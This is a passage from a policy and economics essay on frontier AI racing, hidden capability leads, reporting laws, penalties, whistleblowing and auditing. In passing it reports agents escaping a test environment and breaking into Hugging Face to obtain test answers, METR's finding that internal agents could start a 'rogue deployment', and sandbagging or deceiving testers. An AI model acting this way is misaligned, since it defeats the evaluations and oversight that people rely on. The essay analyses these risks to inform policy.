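Two months earlier, the same economists studied a harsher situation in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the speed of detection. In the later paper, the hidden information is a firm's progress rather than its decision to stop.

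If each firm could see immediately when the other stopped, neither would go beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, the extra profit growth a firm would get from continuing while its rival stands still no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm can then safely stop first, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

With a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues as well. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop may also exist. In an example with constant risk λ, this happens when the average delay is longer than

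(λ − α + β)/(rα).

A more dangerous technology raises this limit. Impatience and a large gain from further development lower it.

If each firm quickly learns when the other has stopped, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, under some conditions on how profits and risk behave at high capability. The firms still go too far, because each would like the other to stop first. But the firm that keeps going gains only what it can earn before it learns of the other's stop, and both firms lose from the continuing danger in the meantime. The average overshoot is therefore at most of the order of 1/ω, and once detection is fast, halving the delay roughly halves this upper limit.

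Faster detection can also do harm when the firms distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If news arrives quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for proof, so one that would have stopped at an agreed date waits instead. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The firms can stop together at an agreed date if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 periods, and stopping first is worthwhile if the delay is about 0.6 periods or less. At delays between those two values, the firms keep racing until disaster occurs.

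That result suggests that modest improvements in openness could do harm among companies with almost no trust in each other, but it assumes that stopping is permanent. An AI company can resume training, as Anthropic plans to do after its delay, so it risks less by slowing down first. However, a company that lost customers and researchers in the meantime might struggle to recover, so the real situation may fall between the two models.

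*Racing to Ruin* also rules out false news, since a signal arrives only when the rival has stopped. A developer that understates its capability sends this kind of false signal. If firms could do that, fast news would be less useful because nobody could act on it with confidence.

### What arriving first is worth

The value of a hidden lead depends on how much customers and investors reward the company that finishes first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates this value for three companies competing to get through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. One company wins a commercial prize. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^0.075, or about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by about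 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

If the companies race once the secret is known, a lead equal to three months of full-speed work brings arrival forward by about three months. On Gan's figures, that raises the chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 38.5%, while a half-month lead raises it to only 34.2%. If the prize were worth $100 billion (another invented number), the lead from a six-month lag at half speed would be worth about $5 billion on average, and the lead from a one-month lag less than $1 billion.

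Gan inferred the 0.075 from an assumption that racing companies put half of their compute into research, not from data on how customers behave. In the calibration, such a company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers total risk by 8.3 percentage points of accumulated hazard. Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the risk it creates account for just 0.75 of those points, and Gan attributed the rest to the contest for the prize. The 0.075 is what a head start would have to be worth for the assumed race to make sense. If it were half as large, the model's companies would put only 8% of their compute into research.

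Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its capability findings at once. No company could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Reporting a score has much less effect, because rivals learn that they are behind without learning how to catch up. A drawback of full publication is that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Delaying publication would bring back some of the competition, because the company that made the discovery would have a head start until it published.

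### The gap in months

Estimates of how long it takes outsiders to learn of internal progress depend on what one counts as the start and end. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, gives some examples. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The work that led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, existed by November 2023, about ten months before o1's release.

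The gap seems to have shortened since then. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation. They guess that the private information an employee gets at a leading company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. But that estimate covers safety methods and company attitudes as well as capabilities. Buck is also already well connected, so an ordinary outsider or a new regulator would probably be further behind.

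Outsiders can learn about a model without being able to use it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The 244-page card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports. Anyone who had waited for a commercial release to learn what the model could do would have waited much longer.

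The last column shows the lead each gap would have allowed if the companies had agreed to work at half speed.

| Case | What the gap measures | Gap | Lead at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | End of main training to release | About 7 months | 3.5 months |
| o1, released in 2024 | First known existence to release | About 10 months | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Internal use to published results | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
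| Employees' advantage, 2026 | Value of all private information | About 2.5 months | 5 weeks |

The Mythos figure excludes the time between the end of training and the first internal use, so the capability is older than six weeks.

Some outsiders see more than the public does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private data on the pace of progress. The public did not see the report until May. This pilot exercise covered only one period, and keeping the lag to a month would require outsiders to check at least monthly. California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on internal risks, but a new capability could still go unreported for up to three months.

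Releasing a model also does not reveal everything a rival or regulator would want to know. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders need to know how far a company has automated its research, even if the model it uses is on sale to the public. Outsiders may be able to test the model without knowing that the company uses it to do, for example, a quarter of its research.

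The gap may widen again as AI does more of the research. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model and may prefer to keep it for its own researchers. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer on this in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public release. Some of those interviewed thought commercial pressure, leaks and a habit of boasting would work against secrecy. These are the expectations of a small group, but Buck and Anders also expect companies to become most secretive when the information matters most.

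The gap in capability can grow even when the gap in months stays constant. The formula L(1 − g) holds only if a firm's top speed never changes. Suppose a company secretly uses its new model to do research, which raises its speed to 1.5 times the old maximum. In six months it completes nine months of work by the old standard, while its rival at half speed completes three. Its lead is then six months of work instead of three.

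### Assumptions that look doubtful

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that an undeployed model neither earns money nor causes danger. But companies use such models to build their successors, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of whatever the company later releases. This makes secret progress more valuable than the first paper assumes, and also more dangerous to the company itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A company that worries about this has a reason to move more slowly during the lag, so the overall effect could be to raise or lower L*.

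The model also has only two companies. In Gan's model, the reduction in risk that a company requires before accepting another month's delay rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This result assumes that total risk stays the same regardless of the number of companies. If each company adds its own risk, competitive pressure is strongest with three companies and weaker with more. Retaliation is also harder to target in a larger group. If one of four companies breaks the agreement and the others respond by racing, the three that kept it also endanger one another.

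Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the payoffs and agree on them. The longest lag that pacing can survive is very sensitive to those payoffs. In the example with a 20% risk, it is ten months if a year of full-speed work multiplies profit by 2.7, but only about six months if that work triples profit. Companies also disagree about the danger. One that puts the yearly risk at 30% would keep the agreement even with a lag of nearly two years, but a rival that puts it at 8% would rather race at any lag. Neither can see the other's estimate, and a company that privately thinks the risk is low has good reason to claim otherwise while the agreement lasts.

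Measurement may be the hardest problem. Both papers treat capability as a single number, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the rival learns that number exactly after the lag. But METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest. A rival that saw such a result could not tell whether OpenAI had broken an agreed pace, made a lucky discovery or scored the test differently. A rival that starts racing after every surprising score will sometimes punish an honest company, but waiting for clearer evidence lengthens the lag.

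## Reporting duties and the cost of a false report

A regulator or rival that cannot measure a company's models has to rely on what the company tells it. Five instruments now shape what the leading developers tell governments and auditors. None requires a company to report a single agreed capability score, and only the EU's maximum fine is large compared with the research gains in the earlier examples.

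| Instrument | What the developer reports | When and to whom | Models used only internally | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments, critical safety incidents | Framework to the public; internal risks every three months and incidents within 15 days to the state | Covered by the three-monthly summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Incidents within 72 hours to the state | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
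| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment with test results, serious incidents | Assessment on release and incidents within 2 to 15 days to the European AI Office | Doubtful if the model is never released | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to models with strong cyber capabilities (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, to federal agencies | Unclear | None in the order |
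| White House accord | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors (voluntary) | No fixed date, to a committee of the company's board | Monitoring covers training | None |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its stricter duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for not following it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models.

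These summaries are confidential, so rivals learn nothing from them. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal risk assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The word "any" also allows weak testing, since a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if they trigger a reporting duty and the law sets no minimum standard for them. In California, the framework offers some protection because a company must carry out any assessment it has promised, but the company writes the framework itself.

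According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks or whether they follow their frameworks. Before passing the bill, lawmakers exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

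The ban may not cover the kind of understatement that matters most for pacing. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a company's internal index shows AI leading 26% of its research, but the company publishes 10%. California would first have to show that the 10% figure was a statement about catastrophic risk. It could argue that automated research makes models more likely to escape control, which is one of the risks the law covers. It would then have to show that the figure was unreasonable or in bad faith, which would be hard if the company had only told its AI rater to be stricter.

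Incident reports could reveal a capability that a company has not announced, but the duty to make them is narrow. In July 2026, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report this. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or mass damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definitions.

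Even when a developer must report an incident, officials could learn that an internal model caused it without learning how capable the model was. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

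New York's law mainly requires faster and more detailed reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state could seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

### What the EU asks of a test

The EU comes closest to making weak testing an offence in itself. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed it, so it must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

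The Code asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risk that a test misses part of a model's ability or that the model deceives the testers, for instance by sandbagging. They can use better tools, more computing time for each answer, or fine-tuning, which worked best in the auditing game. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider as sources of risk.

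Kodama and Chen say the testers should receive access that may include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards, as far as security allows. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Companies should also bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

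A company that signs the Code and then tests a model for an afternoon with poor prompts would therefore struggle to defend the model's low score. The meaning of "state of the art" is still open to argument, particularly for AI research tasks, which have no established elicitation method.

Fault is also easier to prove under the AI Act. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including by giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. California's exemption protects reasonable mistakes, whereas a careless omission may be enough for a fine in the EU. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so companies have little experience of how it will use them.

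The reporting duties are weakest for internal models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Code, companies should assess risk throughout the development of a model they intend to sell. A company that trained a model only to help its own researchers could argue that it has no duty to report to the EU.

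### When a company does not plan to release its model

The same gap appears in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies create a classified set of tests for cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval.

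The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects that this timetable starts from a planned release, which creates what its *Under the Radar* calls the undisclosed-models loophole. AFPI estimates that in early 2026 models known only to company staff were about two months ahead of public ones. It also points out that the government cannot see into a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

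AFPI suggests three fixes. The agencies could interpret the voluntary framework as covering a model at any stage of development once it matches or exceeds the company's best other model. The president could require such access from the top companies. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, including test scores and the computing power used to run them internally.

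The first two repairs would give the government a model much sooner, but both depend on a score. A clear threshold based on the classified tests, which AFPI believes would prevent developers from gaming the duty, would stop a company from arguing that it has not finished a model or will never release it. But the company could still test so lightly that the model never seems to reach the threshold. The tests also cover only cyber capability, so a model that was much better at AI research but no better at hacking would not necessarily qualify. A monthly report is due whatever the model's score, so a company could not avoid it by testing lightly, although the company would still produce the figures.

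The order partly addresses AFPI's objection by letting developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the definition, so review can begin before a model is finished. AFPI acknowledges this but finds it unclear whether the government would get to test the model at that stage. Separately, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major US developers have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Those agreements are also voluntary, and testing before release does not help if the company plans no release.

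Outsiders cannot tell whether the final framework closed the gap. The White House completed it by early August but has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The same article reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. In autumn, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

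The White House accord of 29 September applies earlier in a model's life. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not automated AI research. An internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the board.

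The accord does not require companies to report to the government. It sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*) and does not require companies to publish their audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). A company could comply fully without the regulator learning anything about its strongest model.

Neither the order nor the accord sets a penalty for a false report. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency can still be a crime under general US law, even if the company made it voluntarily. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, so the law again does little to deter weak testing.

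### Two bills that would cover internal models

Two bills before Congress would cover more of what AI companies do internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to publish how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

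The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of 1 December, the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, might go ahead with her reworked version without him, according to the Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

Trahan's changes may matter for enforcement as well as disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the July version because it would permanently override state laws and give enforcement to a single Commerce official. He argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that if that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody could. The chance of detecting a false report would then be close to zero, whatever the maximum fine. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict.

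The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, deals more directly with capability. It would require reports on internal models, even if no harm has occurred, including any model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate advanced AI research. But the word "unprompted" could exclude many models, because a company's research agents normally work on instructions. A model that did a month's research when told to might not count.

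Neither bill has become law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### Real penalties in the payoff condition

None of these laws takes away research chips. Suppose, though, that a regulator set each company's ration from the reports it already files, and take the earlier values of $2 billion for the research gain (G) and $0.5 billion for the lost commercial benefit (R). The earlier condition, p < (G − R)/(G + F), assumes that the regulator recovers all of G on discovery. If it recovers nothing, the developer keeps G in every case and understating pays when

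p < (G − R) / F.

To deter the developer, the detection probability has to be at least as high as these cut-offs:

| Instrument | Penalty (F) | Needed if the regulator recovers all of G | Needed if it recovers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or accord | none | 75% | Cannot deter |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 75% | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 75% | Cannot deter |
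| Draft behind the FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 63% | Cannot deter |
| EU AI Act, company with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 43% | 100% |
| EU AI Act, company with $100 billion turnover | $3 billion | 30% | 50% |

The fourth row uses the June discussion draft's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill introduced in July may differ. The turnover figures are invented.

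California's fine hardly affects the decision. The $1 million maximum equals the research gain from 20 chips at the earlier value of $50,000 each, and the imaginary developer had 40,000 chips at stake. To reach the $6 billion penalty in the earlier examples, the state would have to prove 6,000 separate violations and get the maximum for each. Restoring the original $10 million limit would barely change the result.

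Only the EU's fine rises with a company's turnover. It may still be too small to deter a developer that sells little but does a lot of research, because G depends on research chips. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine.

These are maximum penalties for proven violations, and authorities rarely impose the maximum for a first offence. For weak testing outside the EU, the realistic penalty is probably zero, so recovering the research gain would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

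### A lower penalty for coming forward

Raising p is expensive because someone has to investigate. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can save some of this cost by charging offenders less if they report themselves, since it no longer needs to investigate them. If the government sets the reduced penalty at, or slightly below, what an offender who kept quiet would pay on average, offenders prefer to come forward. Deterrence does not fall, because people deciding whether to offend face about the same expected cost as before.

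A developer that has understated its capability might face a 30% chance of discovery, which would bring a $6 billion penalty and the loss of the $2 billion research gain. Keeping quiet would then cost it 0.3 × $8 billion, or $2.4 billion on average. Coming forward would cost it the $2 billion for certain plus a reduced penalty, so it would prefer to come forward if the reduced penalty were below $0.4 billion.

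With California's $1 million penalty, keeping quiet costs the company only about $0.6 billion on average, while coming forward costs at least $2 billion, so even waiving the entire penalty would not persuade it to correct its report. Reducing the penalty for companies that come forward works only when the penalty is substantial or discovery is already very likely.

A lower penalty for voluntary corrections might be most useful for a company that honestly reported a low score and then got a higher one from a better test. The company now knows its old report is wrong. If the penalty for correcting it is as severe as the penalty for being caught, the company may say nothing, which turns an innocent mistake into deliberate understatement.

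But the discount must not be too large. If coming forward carried no penalty, a company could understate its capabilities in January, use the extra chips until July, and confess just before a product release exposed the understatement. The reduced penalty therefore has to include whatever the company gained in the meantime.

Kaplow and Shavell's offenders also know that they have offended, whereas a developer that tested weakly may not know that it has understated its capabilities. A discount for confessing gives it no reason to find out. The developer could even stop running better tests, because only those would reveal something to confess, so Arnold and Llerena's minimum standard for assessments matters. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company is not punished for testing thoroughly. But a reallocation rule cannot use an anonymous figure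 to set one company's ration.

### Penalties that keep companies away

In a voluntary scheme, a penalty large enough to stop companies from understating their capabilities may also deter honest companies from joining, because the regulator might penalise them wrongly.

Let q be the chance that an honest company is wrongly penalised, and let V be what taking part is worth to it after all other costs. It joins only if qF is less than V. For honest reporting to be better than understating, the penalty must also satisfy

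(p − q)F > (1 − p)G − R.

With G and R as before and V at $300 million (also invented), the two conditions give these limits:

| Chance of catching understating (p) | Chance of penalising an honest company (q) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | $3.6 billion | $6 billion |
| 30% | 10% | $4.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 60% | 10% | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |

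In the second row, no penalty works because any penalty large enough to deter understating also drives honest companies away. Better detection solves this problem in the third row, even though the rate of wrongful penalties stays the same. The false alarms in the auditing game suggest that wrongful penalties are a serious danger.

A scheme without fines can also discourage companies from disclosing capabilities if showing a strong model leads to restrictions. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a demonstration that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and the department did not lift the controls on Fable until 30 June. The controls were separate from the voluntary framework, but a developer would probably remember them when deciding whether to show the government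 its next model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. It also warns that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The largest developers have participated so far. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Smaller firms may be more hesitant because they have not seen the rules. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies outside the briefings would not opt in to a framework they knew little about. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

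A legal duty avoids much of this problem because a company cannot decline it. The company can still keep a model out of the jurisdiction, for example by not selling it in Europe, so even the EU cannot raise its penalties without limit.

### Employees who can report

An employee who reveals a false report raises p without the regulator having to investigate every company. SB 53 gives special protection to California-based employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. Their employer may not punish them for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. They can disclose the information to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.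 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, with monthly updates on the company's investigation.

An older general law protects other employees in California if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a statute. Kodama and Chen give the example of a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so an engineer outside the safety team could report one under this law.

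Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Companies often use outside specialists to test models, so some of the people most likely to notice weak elicitation may have less protection than the staff who commissioned the test.

In the EU, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts come under EU law have also had enforceable protection, but an employee in San Francisco may have to rely on the company's promise. Both can use the AI Office's online reporting tool.

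The number of people who know about a false report matters a great deal. If n people know and each independently has a probability s of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If 20 people each independently have a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 33%. It rises to 64% if each has a 5% chance, and to the 75% that California's fine would require if each has a chance of just under 7%. Legal protection could plausibly move employees between these levels, since a person who fears losing a career and valuable shares has good reason to stay silent.

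The formula probably overstates the chance of a report. People on one team hear the same explanation for a low score, so if one of them accepts it, the others may too. A company can also restrict the full results to a few people. If five people have them and each has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports falls to 23%, and the regulator would still need to confirm what the employee said.

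The legal standards also cover false statements more clearly than statements based on light testing. An employee who has seen a score of 80 reported as 60 has good grounds to claim a violation. An employee who only thinks the company should have spent another month on elicitation may have no violation to report, and would have to argue that the light testing hid a catastrophic danger.

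## Who audits, who pays and what they can see

A regulator can rely on auditors instead of waiting for an employee to speak up. In most industries, though, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts new ones. Under a reallocation rule, a developer would do best with an auditor that tests lightly and accepts the company's explanation for a low score.

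### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and send the readings to the state regulator. On paper the penalties are severe, since the regulator can decertify an auditor that files inaccurate reports and close a plant that submits none.

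*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that some auditors were not taking the measurements at all.

The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

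- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

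The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without telling their auditors, to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, much as French firms bunch at 49 employees.

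| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Concentrations on one common measure of water pollution were about half those under the old system, according to a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

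The new system's incentives seem to have mattered more than the character of the auditors it attracted. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance less often at plants that had not chosen it than at plants that had.

The economists introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

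A second experiment tested whether the regulator could get the same result by inspecting plants more often itself. The experiment raised inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year. The regulator cited the plants with extra inspections more than twice as often, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly in Duflo and colleagues' preliminary analysis. In the payoff condition, a higher probability of detection has little effect if detection rarely leads to a penalty.

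### What carries over to AI companies

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and a few small evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, most of them nonprofits. Choosing among three evaluators at random would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient. But each evaluator would expect to audit the same developer again soon, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms.

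Nonprofit evaluators may also need the reform less. Gujarat's largest plants already used big, mostly nonprofit institutions as auditors, and Duflo and colleagues speculate that these had more reputation to protect and less reason to distort results to win business. The experiment did not cover those auditors, so it did not test this idea.

Repeat checks could work even better for AI than for factories, because a second evaluator could test the same saved copy of a model, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. However, Gujarat's auditors and checkers used the same equipment and procedures, while METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with the scoring method. A regulator that had fixed the method might pay an evaluator less whenever a second team with the same budget got a much higher honest score from the same model. This would reward evaluators for thorough elicitation, which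 a developer hoping for a low score would rather avoid.

The biggest difference is that an AI company can deceive even an honest evaluator. An honest auditor in Gujarat could measure a plant's emissions by sampling its chimney, but an AI evaluator may test a model that the company has deliberately weakened, or may never hear about a stronger one. Changing who pays the evaluator does not solve this problem, so the evaluator also needs access to the company's models.

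### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders who have only published documents can find faults in a company's reasoning but can do little to check its facts. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. They had little contact with the company, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

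The reviewers did find a serious weakness in the argument. Google DeepMind had reasoned that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. But this kind of review does not establish whether the company's testers brought out everything the model could do. For a capability trigger, the uncertainty about tools matters just as much.

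In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. They did not design the levels specifically for understated capability, but their descriptions suggest what an auditor could catch at each one.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Understating it could plausibly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the best current practice | Largely information from the company, mainly about one system | Weak testing of the model supplied, if the auditor runs its own tests |
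| AAL-2, the near-term goal for leading developers | More non-public information and a view of the whole company | A stronger internal model that appears in records or interviews |
| AAL-3, not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions about what the company says | More cases of selective or incomplete evidence |
| AAL-4, not yet feasible | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would materially affect the result | Deliberate concealment, including a weakened or substituted model |

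AAL-2 looks like the minimum for a reallocation rule, because an auditor who sees only the submitted model can't tell whether the company has a better one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, staff and information on how the company divides its compute, with more access at higher levels of assurance. An interview with the engineers who run a cluster might reveal a model that the company left out of its report. But only AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out deliberate deception, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

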